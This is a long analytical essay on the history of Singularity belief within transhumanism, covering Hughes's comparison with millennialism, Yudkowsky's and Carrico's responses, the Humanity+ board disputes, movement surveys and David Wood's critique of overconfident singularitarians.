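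Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity but reversed the comparison between the Singularity and religion. He suggested that people may long for salvation because the longing prepares them for the Singularity, and that irrational belief systems have hijacked this longing. No evidence could count against this suggestion, since it fits every religion that has promised paradise. Kurzweil also didn't identify a process that could have given people such foresight. In the same reply he called halting technological progress "essentially impossible", although More thought that a belief in inevitability helped make people passive.

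### Hughes on millennialism

Hughes (2008) worked out the comparison in most detail, in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*. He defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and a perfect one will replace it, and that a redeemer will defeat the wicked and raise up the righteous. He found it in many cultures, for example among Chinese peasants who followed rebels claiming to be the coming Buddha, and in secular movements such as revolutionary socialism and fascism. Researchers had already studied how people's cultural outlook affects their view of risks such as handguns and nuclear power. Hughes argued that a different and deeper set of biases affects judgements about threats to the whole species.

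He distinguished two kinds of millennialist, using terms from Christian theology. Pre-millennialists expect most people to die in a time of suffering while an elect few are saved. Post-millennialists believe that the perfect age will come only if people work hard to improve this world, so only they have a clear reason to work for everybody's future.

In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, lists the four habits Hughes warned against. Hughes's 2012 description of the Singularitarians provides an example of each.

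| Habit | Effect on judgement | Example from Hughes's account |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian optimism | People underrate risks | Kurzweil expects very long lives and cures for hunger and climate change by 2050 |
| Apocalyptic pessimism | People overrate risks | The computer scientist Hugo de Garis thinks runaway robots more likely than a happy outcome |
| Fatalist passivity | People see no point in acting | Kurzweil says that wars and depressions have not slowed the trend |
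| Exclusive messianism | People rely on a small group to save everyone | The Singularity Institute tries to build a friendly superintelligence |

Hughes's clearest example of a pre-millennialist division between the elect and the damned came from Moravec, who had written that beings who failed to keep up with their neighbours would probably be eaten and their material put to other uses, and that this might be a routine fate for humans who stayed too long on Earth. Hughes compared this to damnation for late adopters. He was harsher about the Singularity Institute, which was trying to build a machine that would protect humanity from hostile machines. He called this "semi-monastic" effort a form of magical thinking.

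The four habits are useful warnings, but they do not show who is biased. Hughes has one label for people who expect too much danger and another for people who expect too little, so he could label almost any forecaster. Someone must estimate the danger independently to know whether either label applies. The charge of magical thinking has the same weakness. A small group that tries to design a safe superintelligence is thinking magically only if it has no plausible way to succeed, which is a technical question. The institute did not build one, and comparing it with messianic movements cannot explain why.

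### Yudkowsky's reply

Hughes had first made the argument more bluntly. On 6 January 2002 he asked the extropians list to comment on a draft of *The Politics of Transhumanism*, and Yudkowsky replied within two hours. The draft traced the Singularity to a "transcultural millenarian impulse" and called it a "techno-Rapture" for alienated and relatively powerless enthusiasts. Hughes said that the belief helped extropians dismiss the dangers of new technology, and that the Singularity, like the Second Coming, required no collective action.

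Yudkowsky's main objection was that advocates of the Singularity gave specific technical reasons for their belief, so a critic had to show that those reasons were insufficient before claiming that the belief needed religious fervour to sustain it. If the reasons were good, they might be why people believed.

Yudkowsky added that an old wish can become achievable. People had always wanted to fly and had told stories of winged angels, and the Wright brothers eventually built a working airplane. He thought the wish to live forever might come true in the same way. He was right that wishing for a technology does not make it impossible. But people also tried for centuries to build perpetual-motion machines, so the example of flight does not show whether a particular wish is achievable. Singularitarians often hoped for both superhuman machines and endless life, but each hope needed its own evidence.

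Yudkowsky also checked Hughes's source, a chapter by John Bozeman on technological millenarianism in the United States. He reported that Bozeman mentioned the Singularity only in passing, alongside other ideas he considered millenarian, and gave no evidence that they were connected.

The rest of the reply disputed Hughes's facts. Hughes had defined the Singularity as a social rupture caused by several technologies, which Yudkowsky considered an outsider's definition. Yudkowsky denied that believers dismissed the dangers, and said he had probably been the most worried participant in a debate about runaway nanomachines. He responded to the claim that no collective action was needed by asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He also said that the institute wanted everyone to benefit, and that the very few people who hoped to save themselves by staying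 ahead of everybody else soon lost influence in Singularity groups because they had no interest in working together.

These answers fit Yudkowsky's own group better than the whole movement. Moravec, who sat on the Extropy Institute's board, had told a critic that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Yudkowsky also argued that an idea popular among scientifically literate rationalists was unlikely to have millenarian roots. This was his weakest point, because Marxists also claimed to be scientific. Hughes compared the Singularity to Marx's revolution, describing both as sudden worldwide breaks caused by technological change, after which nobody can predict the form of society.

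By the next day Hughes had replied that he wished he had paid more attention to Yudkowsky's work before writing the essay. He called the comparison a sociological observation, not an insult, and admitted that he felt a millennial longing himself. He placed Yudkowsky among the post-millennialists, who work to build the better world. Yudkowsky objected that if Hughes meant only the universal hope for a better world, he should find another term, since "millennial" suggested "a God that thinks in base-ten round numbers". He also pointed out that the draft used the term to explain beliefs Hughes considered false and harmful.

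Yudkowsky was right that the draft had not used the word neutrally. But he went too far when he said that the "material reality of the Singularity" made any appeal to millennial traditions unnecessary, because the dispute was over whether the Singularity was real.

In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (March 2002) granted that, among millenarian beliefs, belief in the Singularity was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" about measurable trends. He no longer said that its roots were millenarian, but that visions of apocalypse and redemption helped make it popular. This is a better claim, because an idea can have good arguments behind it and still attract many people for other reasons. But Hughes kept the term "techno-Rapture" and the remark about collective action, although Yudkowsky had given him a counterexample.

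### What the resemblance can establish

In 2012 Hughes traced the desire for longer lives and a better society from the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, through Jewish, Christian and Buddhist prophecy, to Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet, who expected reason to conquer disease and death. *Singularitarianism and the New Millennium*, a 2018 dissertation, traces a similar history from medieval Christendom to the Singularitarians. These histories make a religious ancestry more plausible than Bozeman's passing mention did. But they also include Francis Bacon, who in the seventeenth century imagined scientists working to cure disease and prolong life. Modern medicine shares that ancestry, which doesn't make vaccines less effective.

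A belief's emotional appeal affects how much evidence its popularity provides. Suppose, for illustration, that people who study an argument accept it 90% of the time if it is good and 30% of the time if it is bad. One person's acceptance then triples the odds that the argument is good. If the hope of living forever raises the second figure to 80%, acceptance increases the odds by only an eighth. A listener should therefore examine the argument itself when many of its supporters badly want it to be true.

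The same caution applies to people who reject the Singularity because it embarrasses them or because they have accepted death, and to people with money at stake. Grba (2025) finds speculation about superintelligence and the Singularity in corporate rhetoric as well as in social movements, and companies that sell AI have a commercial reason to encourage it.

Critics also point to the long record of failed prophecy. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council applies the comparison to people who fear AI, and mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The list is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but failed predictions based on scripture are not evidence about computers. It also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

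AI developers also differ from most earlier believers because they can try to build what they predict. The Millerites, an American movement that expected Christ's return in 1844, could only wait for it. Companies that expect superintelligence spend vast sums trying to create it, which may make the forecast more likely to come true, whatever their motives.

### Signs of religious reasoning

The way people handle evidence is a better test than the content of their hopes. Four habits would support the charge of religious-style reasoning:

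- They move a date after it fails but keep the argument that produced it.
- They treat doubt as disloyalty instead of answering it.
- They cannot name anything that would count against their belief.
- They expect to be saved because they believed.

Several forecasts of the Singularity's date failed. But Yudkowsky later disowned the theories behind his early dates, and Vinge described what people would see if he was wrong. A believer protecting a prophecy would have little reason to do either.

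There is more evidence that some believers resented objections. Hanson met resentment from Vinge's admirers, and Goertzel met it from readers who hoped his project would fail. But moral anger is not necessarily a sign of faith. Someone who sincerely thinks a project could kill everyone will condemn it, however strong or weak the evidence for that opinion. Condemning a person merely for doubting would be a clearer sign of faith. Yudkowsky called Hughes's comparison "extreme fighting words" but answered it in detail, and he had welcomed objections from More and Hanson in 1998.

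Yudkowsky failed the third test in 1998, when he rejected every historical comparison that Hanson offered, but passed it ten years later, when he listed outcomes that would count against his expectation of a local takeoff.

On salvation, Hughes quoted a Wikipedia list of differences between the Singularity and the Rapture, which he assumed a Singularitarian had written. According to the list, the Singularity has an uncertain outcome, depends on human action, gives insiders no privileges and brings no revenge on unbelievers. Yudkowsky's principles fit this description well, but Kurzweil's view of progress as nearly inevitable fits it less well because it leaves little for human action to decide. Moravec expected those who lagged behind to perish because they could not compete, not as punishment for disbelief. The charge of religious reasoning therefore has to be judged separately for each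 thinker.

### Believers who accept the comparison

Some scholars call transhumanism a religion without meaning that its forecasts are irrational. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász (2026) start from the psychologist William James's definition of religion as what individuals feel, do and experience in relation to whatever they consider divine. For James, a mystical experience is hard to put into words, seems to reveal knowledge, passes quickly and is outside the person's control. Horváth and Lovász argue that transhumanists have a "technognostic" religion, which combines trust in technology with a religious hope for transcendence. They build on the historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who calls transhumanism a "secular faith", and on the anthropologist Jon Bialecki's study of Mormon transhumanists.

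This definition may describe how some transhumanists feel, but their awe at a forecast doesn't show whether the forecast is sound. The definition is also so broad that Horváth and Lovász ask whether a video conference might be an early transhumanist ritual, since the participants leave their bodies behind. They describe the Singularity as a "godlike" AI beyond human control, which makes the religious reading easier. More's gradual Surge is much harder to read that way.

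In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*, Singler (2019) draws on fieldwork among transhumanists and groups concerned with the Singularity to study their anxiety about a posthuman future. Such research can show how expecting this future affects people, whether or not they are right to expect it.

Other believers use religious ideas and practices themselves. The futurist John Smart likens his "Global Brain", a collective mind of people and machines, to the Omega Point, where the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed humanity would unite with God. According to VoegelinView's *Technological Religions*, the engineer Anthony Levandowski reopened his AI church, Way of the Future, in 2023 and claimed that several thousand people wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it. Another group, Theta Noir, uses ritual to celebrate the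 expected arrival of a superorganism "born of code".

The Mormon Transhumanist Association made the most careful case in 2006, when it set out parallels between the Singularity and the Mormon Millennium, the age of peace that follows Christ's return. In both, great and unexpected change is near, minds and bodies may change in many ways, lives may extend indefinitely, and human work may help bring the change about. Mormons may perform transfiguration and resurrection for one another as religious ordinances, much as scientists may provide the technology for very long lives. Members who take this seriously have a religious duty to act, so their faith does not lead to the passivity that More feared.

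Cannon also found religious reasons to avoid each of the habits on Hughes's list. He countered optimism with scriptural warnings that the Millennium will not end evil, and pessimism with the teaching that Earth should become heaven. He told fatalists to read dark prophecies as warnings that people can act on. He also wrote that everyone, Mormon or not, is called to take on the identity of Christ and help save others, rather than leaving that role to a single redeemer or an elite.

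## Did Singularity advocacy distort transhumanist politics?

Belief in the Singularity suits libertarian politics if the believer expects it to arrive and go well without anyone steering it. A believer who expects it to go badly by default has reason to want strong government control. Technoprogressives such as Hughes mainly had the first kind of believer in mind, and they were right that this view leaves little role for politics. Their wider claim that Singularity advocacy pulled the movement to the right has less support.

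### Principles or predictions

Technoprogressives and libertarians at first disagreed about ordinary policy, such as whether new technologies need public research money and safety rules, and whether fair access to human enhancement requires universal health care. Hughes thought the Singularity gave libertarians a way to avoid these questions. If superhuman machines will soon end poverty and disease, nobody has to redistribute wealth or cut carbon emissions now. If nothing can stop the trend, nobody has to organise to bring it about. And if governments are too slow to prevent a disaster, only a few programmers can.

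In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) said that the libertarians Peter Thiel and Peter Diamandis dismissed inequality and global warming for this reason. Thiel, an investor, was the Singularity Institute's main backer, and Diamandis co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Hughes did not quote either man.

Hughes accepted that rapid, large advances in AI, brain science and uploading were plausible, and that people should prepare for them. But he wanted public policy to make the results safe and share the benefits fairly. Some Singularitarians argued that only a friendly superhuman AI could protect people from a hostile one. Hughes preferred to start from existing disputes over cyber-crime and cyber-warfare. He reasoned that software can be dangerous without being intelligent, and that rules made now might help control more capable programs later.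 Others expected self-replicating machines to provide everything for everyone. Hughes asked how people would live once most jobs had gone, and whether they could get a basic income without first winning arguments about welfare and taxation.

Mike Treder, who worked for the IEET and sat on the board of Humanity+, had made a similar case without blaming libertarians. Treder (2009), in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, argued that the institute should develop principles for guiding technology instead of championing one vision of the future. Companies and governments shape new technologies through decisions about funding, regulation and use. Since nobody can know whether some invention will suddenly change everything, he wanted people to take part in those decisions now. He quoted the futurist Jamais Cascio, an IEET fellow, who complained that leading advocates described the future "in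 language devoid of politics and culture". Cascio thought politics and culture were among the factors most likely to shape an intelligence explosion, so a person could accept his criticism and still expect one to happen.

Treder had also reported that only 6% of respondents to an IEET poll thought a Singularity was certain before the middle of the century. He withdrew the figure after a reader pointed out that the software showed each statement's popularity relative to the others. If a poll offered 16 statements and everyone agreed with all of them, each would score about 6%. The poll therefore did not show how many readers expected a Singularity, and the relevant statement was only about certainty.

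### Who supported the Singularity?

The survey that Hughes discussed in 2013 is more useful, although it covered the IEET's own audience. Almost half of respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent. A quarter supported only transhumanism, and about a third supported neither.

Many people on the left found singularitarianism attractive, so the political results don't fit a simple link with libertarianism. All the leftists who were not transhumanists were indifferent or opposed to it, as were 40% of the technoprogressives. But 58% of the radical leftists supported it, compared with 45% of everybody else. Hughes suggested that a sudden break leading to a new social order has long appealed to revolutionaries. "Everybody else" includes liberals and conservatives as well as libertarians, so this comparison cannot show whether libertarians were keener than the radical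 left.

Only 52% of singularitarianism's supporters expected emerging technologies to cause abrupt, cataclysmic change across the world by 2050, compared with 31% of people who did not support it. Hughes concluded that it was unclear what supporters meant by the Singularity. This also weakens his political argument, because a person who expects gradual change has no obvious reason to ignore taxes or health care.

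### Carrico's "superlative" technology talk

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California at Berkeley, extended the criticism to transhumanism as a whole. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007), he argued that transhumanists turn three attributes of God into engineering goals. He paired each goal with something people can work on together now.

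| Attribute of God | "Superlative" goal | Present-day counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Knowledge backed by evidence |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Health care based on consent |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Shared wealth |

Carrico thought the superlative goals drew their emotional force from religion and their practical meaning from their present-day counterparts. Longer life, for example, has to come from medicine, and people must decide who pays for medicine and who receives it. He believed that people who think of longevity as a future engineering triumph lose sight of those decisions.

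Carrico reduced his case to five charges in a reply to the Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco, published by the IEET. Superlative talk is so unrealistic that it disrupts urgent public debate. It stirs up irrational fears and fantasies about technology. It encourages faith-like groups whose members build their identity around an imagined future. It promotes elitist attitudes that suit people who already hold power, whatever politics its advocates profess. It also shows in extreme form the faults of mainstream talk about progress and global development.

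The charge of unrealistic hope did not fit Prisco well. He expected people to develop uploading by the end of the century or in the next one, though not in his lifetime. He had arranged for cryonic suspension, the freezing of his body after death in the hope of later revival, because he thought any chance was better than none. Carrico had a better reply to Prisco's claim that bodies must be machines if nothing supernatural exists. Carrico argued that a machine is something somebody designed, and that many natural things scientists can explain, such as organisms, are not machines in that sense. But this does not show that uploading is impossible.

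A more careful exchange took place in the comments on Carrico's blog, where a reader calling himself "Utilitarian" summarised Carrico's critique in ten points and answered each one. He agreed that "immortality" and "post-scarcity" literally describe things that nobody is likely to achieve. He also agreed that many transhumanists gave too little weight to the doubts of mainstream scientists, that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected politics, and that libertarian dogma was common in the movement and frustrating.

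Utilitarian suspected that when Carrico accused people of ignoring politics, he was sometimes criticising them for not sharing his own political preferences. Utilitarian also thought that reducing the risk of human extinction deserved more weight than solving immediate problems. Someone who reasons this way has decided that something else matters more than public health, rather than being distracted from it. Carrico could dispute that decision, but showing that it draws attention away from public health would not be enough, because Utilitarian already accepted that consequence.

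Utilitarian replied that people could also compare environmentalism or socialism to religion, so they still had to examine the technical claims. He saw nothing transcendental in the idea that an AI might improve itself rapidly for a time. This is a good answer to Carrico's table. A superintelligence does not need to know everything, so the old puzzles about an all-knowing God do not apply to it.

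In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) later explained more clearly how talk of inevitable progress takes politics out of the discussion. He argued that "technology" in general does not exist. There are only particular tools and techniques, some of which advance while others stall, and each helps some people more than others. Calling them all "accelerating" hides the question of who gains. Progress can also be measured only against a goal, and people disagree about goals. More had also observed that technologies advance at different speeds, but he used this to argue about timing rather than power.

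Carrico supported this with past promises that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter and that automation would bring leisure and prosperity to everyone. He argued that automation had instead concentrated wealth at the top because unions were weak and taxes were not progressive enough. He also complained that American senators cited futurologists' claims about longer lives when they proposed raising the retirement age, although people who work for a living had gained much less than those claims implied. If he was right about the senators, a forecast had a political effect before anyone knew whether it was true.

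His judgement of AI was much worse. In the same essay he wrote that Moore's law was no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI soon than a growing pile of sand was. Faster chips made today's AI possible, though not by themselves, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Although Carrico's account of who gains from technology does not depend on his forecast, his first charge does, because discussing advanced AI disrupts public debate much less if advanced AI is coming.

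### From IEET fellow to opponent

Carrico began as an ally. He was a fellow of the IEET from 2004 to 2008, according to the institute's note under his 2007 essay. In *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (2004), he mildly advised fellow supporters of new technology to stop calling opponents "luddites", since many people who reject one technology rely on others and are grateful for them. In January 2005 Hughes interviewed Carrico, then the institute's Human Rights fellow, for the IEET's *Technoprogressives* (2005). The two also defended a basic income on a conference panel that year.

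Carrico also helped define the movement's left wing. *The Third Axis* (Hyink, 2005) quotes his description of "tech-progressivism" as active support for technological development and for people's freedom to modify their bodies and minds. He added that such developments can be liberating when democratic authorities regulate them and people share the costs, risks and benefits fairly.

By October 2007 Carrico was in open conflict with other transhumanists. His *Superlative Church* (2007) reproduces a complaint from Prisco that his language was insulting. By then Carrico was calling transhumanist organisations a "Robot Cult", which probably made the conflict worse, but he also had a principled reason for leaving. *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (Cannon, 2009) reports Carrico's view that transhumanism without its superlative hopes would be nothing more than his own technoprogressive politics.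 On that view, a separate transhumanist movement adds only the part that Carrico considered harmful. Cannon agreed that superlative thinking does harm but denied that transhumanism depends on it.

The transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov gave the opposite answer. *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (Carrico, 2009) quotes him as openly embracing superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance as "a perfect summary of what we want and need". Cannon's reply and Anissimov's cannot both describe the whole movement, and Carrico could reasonably say that some transhumanists held the views he criticized.

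In 2009 Carrico turned against Hughes, though he still shared Hughes's support for a basic income and his dislike of apocalyptic forecasts. Hughes had presented the Singularitarians as a subculture and technoprogressive policy as part of transhumanism. Carrico thought Hughes had this backwards, because most transhumanists believed in some version of the Singularity and few campaigned for a basic income. He also rejected the idea of a movement broad enough for socialists and anarcho-capitalists. In his view, politics determines how people develop and use a technology, so people with opposite politics have no common "technology politics" to promote. He argued that Hughes was helping the right by pretending that they did.

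The survey that Hughes reported four years later supports Carrico on numbers, since about two thirds of the transhumanists who responded supported singularitarianism to some extent. Carrico's charge that Hughes was helping the right is harder to establish, because Hughes used his position to argue for regulation and redistribution. Carrico eventually gave up the technoprogressive label too. P2P Foundation Wiki's *Dale Carrico on Technoprogressive Politics* records his later view that the democratic left needs to understand science and technology but does not need a separate politics for them.

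### The contest for the board

This disagreement reached the board of the World Transhumanist Association while the organisation was adopting its new name, Humanity+. Hughes wrote in 2012 that libertarians and Singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to take over the board. He said they pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, who led a project to build self-governing cities at sea. According to Hughes, the two groups then came to dominate the movement with the help of Thiel's money.

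Hughes was on the losing side, and the surviving election notices support only part of his account. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008), any dues-paying member could run and vote, and candidates sent their statements to Hughes, the board's secretary. The five candidates with the most votes would serve two years, and the next two would serve one.

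The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists the results. Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Todd Huffman and Mike LaTorra won the five full terms. Friedman, Jonas Lamis and Treder received only one-year terms. Four of these eight people (Dvorsky, Goertzel, LaTorra and Treder) had ties to the IEET, the circle that Hughes says lost.

A year later, in January 2010, the IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were "stepping down" and that Goertzel would chair the board. Dvorsky had a year left in his term. The notice did not mention a takeover. Cannon (2010), in *MTA Affiliation and Unaffiliation with Humanity+*, also wrote that Bostrom and Hughes "chose not to continue". Both descriptions are compatible with pressure behind the scenes, since people who expect to be outvoted often resign, but they make it unlikely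 that the 2009 election directly removed the left.

Hughes had also been shifting his work to the IEET. *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006) reports that he resigned as executive director mainly to put more effort into the IEET, and that Prisco replaced him. When the four left the board, one reader of the IEET's notice called it a formal "divorce" between the two organisations and hoped Humanity+ would now concentrate on "radical and visionary futurism". Another thanked Hughes for putting up with "all those rightists".

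There was political discontent before the vote. *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009), a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, complained that the association gave too much attention to policy, government and control. The writer preferred freedom and "getting things done directly". This fits Hughes's description of libertarian opposition, but the post doesn't mention the Singularity.

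Singularity organisations did take an interest in the next election. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) lists Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute, among the candidates. David Orban and Natasha Vita-More, who were also standing, advised Singularity University, and the Singularity Institute had helped fund another candidate, Joel Pitt, to work on Goertzel's OpenCog. Yet their statements mostly concerned recruitment, publicity and public understanding. Vassar pointed to the conferences he had organised and the graduate students he had brought into the movement, not to any political programme.

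In April 2010 the new board then ended Humanity+'s links with all affiliated groups, including the Singularity Institute and the IEET. This does not look like a victory for the Singularity Institute. Cannon suspected that the directors cut off every group because they wanted to drop his Mormon association without seeming hostile to religion.

Hughes's own surveys of the association between 2003 and 2007 raise a further difficulty, because they found that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. A libertarian campaign could still have won if few of the left-wing members paid dues or voted. Otherwise, many of them must have chosen candidates for reasons other than politics. The notices give no vote counts, so we can't tell which happened. They support Hughes's claim that the technoprogressive leaders lost their place in the association, but they do not show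 that Singularitarians planned this or that Thiel paid for it.

### Does the Singularity favour libertarians?

In 2002 Yudkowsky had answered the charge about collective action by pointing to the Singularity Institute's work. Utilitarian later described that work as an attempt to build a project outside companies and armed forces, and to publish research that would make future corporate or military projects safer. Hughes had asked for both collective action and public policy, and a privately funded group is only the first. Bostrom's career is a better example of political engagement. In 2016 the IEET credited his Future of Humanity Institute with putting the risks of AI on the international agenda and helping to launch dozens of projects to reduce them. Concern about superintelligence had thus made AI risk a political issue, although technoprogressives had feared that such concern would keep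 people out of politics.

Yudkowsky first tried to speed up the Singularity and later warned against it, which also shows that believing in it does not determine a person's politics. In 2025 he still expected an intelligence explosion, but he and Nate Soares used their book to call for an international ban on building superintelligence.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, moved the other way. In 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, and a month later he wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". OpenAI would have needed the approval, so commercial interest may explain his change better than any theory of the future. His case still supports part of what Hughes and Carrico feared, because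 a person can promise a Singularity that benefits everyone while opposing rules that would slow his own company.

Doubters divide over regulation too, as the positions of four people discussed earlier show.

| | Wants strong public control of AI | Opposes such control or thinks it futile |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a Singularity | Yudkowsky | Kurzweil |
| Doubts a sudden one | Hughes | More |

Max More came from the libertarian wing of the movement, and his belief in gradual change supports his case against precautionary rules. James Hughes shared that belief but drew the opposite conclusion, that gradual change would be easier for democracies to control. Four people are too few to show how common each combination is, but their examples show that neither view of the Singularity commits anyone to a view of government.

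Thiel has also remained a libertarian since his alliance with the Singularitarians ended. The Washington Post reported that in lectures in 2025 he said a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. Thiel's money may once have tied Singularity advocates to the libertarian right, but Yudkowsky, the best known of them, still demanded one of the strictest controls on technology ever proposed.

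Technoprogressives have increasingly directed their criticism at people who own or promote the technology. In 2009 Hughes called futurists "bourgeois" if they expected technology to end scarcity without public policy, or through free markets alone. He returned to the limits of "bourgeois futurism" in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), and in June 2025 the IEET published an essay on the entanglement of AI and fascism. This criticism is better founded than the claim about Singularity belief, because it concerns who controls and profits from AI and applies whether change is sudden or slow.

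Hughes also saw that public control would create its own political problems. In 2013 he asked whether technoprogressives would support international police action against unsafe AI, and recalled that attempts to control other weapons of mass destruction had led to the invasion of Iraq. He also asked about switches that could cut off dangerous software on the internet, since governments could also use them for censorship. A ban like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want would raise the problem of enforcement as soon as one country refused to comply.

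## Did Singularity advocacy cost the movement credibility or bring it influence?

The word "Singularity" drove away some of the serious readers its advocates most wanted to reach. But founders of several leading AI companies encountered the idea that people may soon build machines far more intelligent than themselves, partly through organisations that transhumanists had started. This helped the movement much less than it helped the idea spread.

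### What transhumanists expected

Many transhumanists never expected a Singularity. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views* (Hughes, 2007) reported 2004 and 2005 surveys of more than 1,100 members of the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes proposed the ten statements with the most agreement as a test of whether someone is a transhumanist. Of the respondents, 92% thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 78% would consider uploading their minds if they had no other way to remain conscious. None of the ten statements mentions a Singularity. This doesn't show that members rejected the idea, because most of the statements concern values, and even the least popular had 76% agreement.

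Three later surveys came closer to addressing the question. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) described the association's 2007 survey. Hank Pellissier ran one in July 2012 for the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist group, and the IEET surveyed its readers in 2013.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Members of the World Transhumanist Association | Will emerging technologies "cause an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040"? | Almost a third said yes |
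| 2012 | 818 people who chose to take part | "What do you predict in the next 50-100 years?" | 56.5% chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity" |
| 2013 | More than 400 IEET readers | Do you support singularitarianism? | A third of the transhumanists were hostile or indifferent |

These figures can't show whether belief rose or fell, because each survey had a different question and different respondents. An "abrupt, cataclysmic" change could be a Singularity or a pandemic that started in a laboratory. A person who expected a happy Singularity might have said no because of the word "cataclysmic".

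Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, gave survey respondents six futures to choose from. The most popular alternative to the Singularity was that "humans will slowly progress", which a quarter of respondents chose. Those who agreed with More's Surge, and so expected fast but continuous progress, had no suitable answer. Pellissier also thanked people who had told their followers about the survey, including David Orban, an adviser to Singularity University with thousands of followers on three social networks. Such recruitment probably raised the share of respondents who expected a Singularity. Amara Angelica, who edited Kurzweil's news site, declined to link to the survey because of concerns about its privacy and methods.

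The 2013 survey repeated the statement from 2007 almost word for word but changed the date to 2050. Hughes reported separate figures for supporters of singularitarianism and for everyone else, which together imply that roughly 40% agreed overall. That is more than in 2007, but the extra ten years or the different audience could explain the increase.

The surveys show that the movement was divided. In the IEET's 2013 survey, 63% of technoprogressive respondents supported singularitarianism, about as many as supported rights for great apes. Hughes added that some Singularitarians considered human enhancement, the transhumanists' original aim, and every other project pointless compared with bringing about a quick and good Singularity. Anyone who judged transhumanism by its Singularitarians was therefore also judging many people who disagreed with them.

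### Wood's Singularity Shadow

David Wood, who considers himself a singularitarian, criticises other believers to defend the idea of the Singularity. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, a chapter of his 2022 book *The Singularity Principles*, he asks why so few people pay serious attention to the prospect of AGI within a few decades. Part of his answer is that confused and wishful believers surround the idea with a "shadow" of seven overlapping faults.

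People commit "timescale determinism" when they confidently predict AGI for a particular year, such as 2045. Wood thinks someone can reasonably give AGI a 50% chance by 2050 or a 10% chance by 2030, but not a high chance of arriving within a narrow range of dates. Confident forecasts of a date usually extend a hardware trend and leave out software, wars, pandemics and economic collapse. A reader who notices these omissions may reject the whole idea along with the date, and the failed forecasts of earlier decades make this more likely.

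"Outcome determinism" is similar overconfidence about what AGI will do. Some enthusiasts assume a supremely intelligent system will also be supremely ethical. Wood replies that there may be no single set of "super ethics", and that an AI on its way to superintelligence might still have serious design faults. He also objects to certainty of doom. "Hyping" means overselling a particular method, company or person. People do it to raise money, win recognition or convince themselves that things will turn out well, and critics who see through the claims may then distrust the entire field.

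Wood also describes "risk complacency", in which some people who hope AGI will cure ageing in time to save their own lives ridicule talk of disaster to keep politicians from slowing the research down. He uses "anti-regulation fundamentalism" for the belief that governments must never pass rules that might delay AGI. He counters it by citing rules that made cars safer, took lead out of petrol and stopped manufacturers from using chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He adds that if no rules exist when AI systems start causing serious accidents, politicians may try to close down the whole project, which is what opponents of regulation fear.

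"Term overloading" is the use of "Singularity" to mean exponential progress, humans transcending biology, or conscious machines, as well as superintelligence. Critics can then refute one meaning and believe they have refuted them all.

The last fault is "preoccupation", the view that nearer problems hardly matter because the Singularity will dwarf or solve them. Wood illustrated it with two pictures from 2020. The cartoonist Graeme MacKay drew a wave labelled COVID-19 with larger waves for recession and climate change behind it, and the blogger Alexander Kruel added two even larger waves for bioterrorism and AI. Wood found the second picture thought-provoking but warned against attending only to the biggest wave, because the others could kill billions of people or leave a damaged society to develop AGI badly. He also expected indifference to such suffering to cause revulsion, "with good reason",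 against people who take the Singularity seriously.

Wood's explanation for the loss of credibility works best for dates, hype and preoccupation, where a sensible reader can see the fault without knowing anything about AI. Complacency about risk may instead attract some readers, such as investors who want to hear good news.

His other main point, made in Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, is that critics make "a bad error of reasoning" when they see these faults and dismiss the whole idea. Carrico, for example, rightly noticed that many enthusiasts ignored politics, but he also dismissed the prospect of superintelligent AI.

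Wood also suggests that some critics make this mistake because they fear that machines will replace or destroy humanity, and others because they want to believe that the human mind is too special for a machine to match. These motives make them receptive to comforting arguments, for example that AI is just another technology or that people can always unplug it. He may be right about some critics, but he still has to answer their arguments, just as Hughes does after diagnosing millennialism in believers. Wood calls all the arguments flawed, but the chapter deals mostly with the motives behind them.

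### The Singularity Institute drops the word

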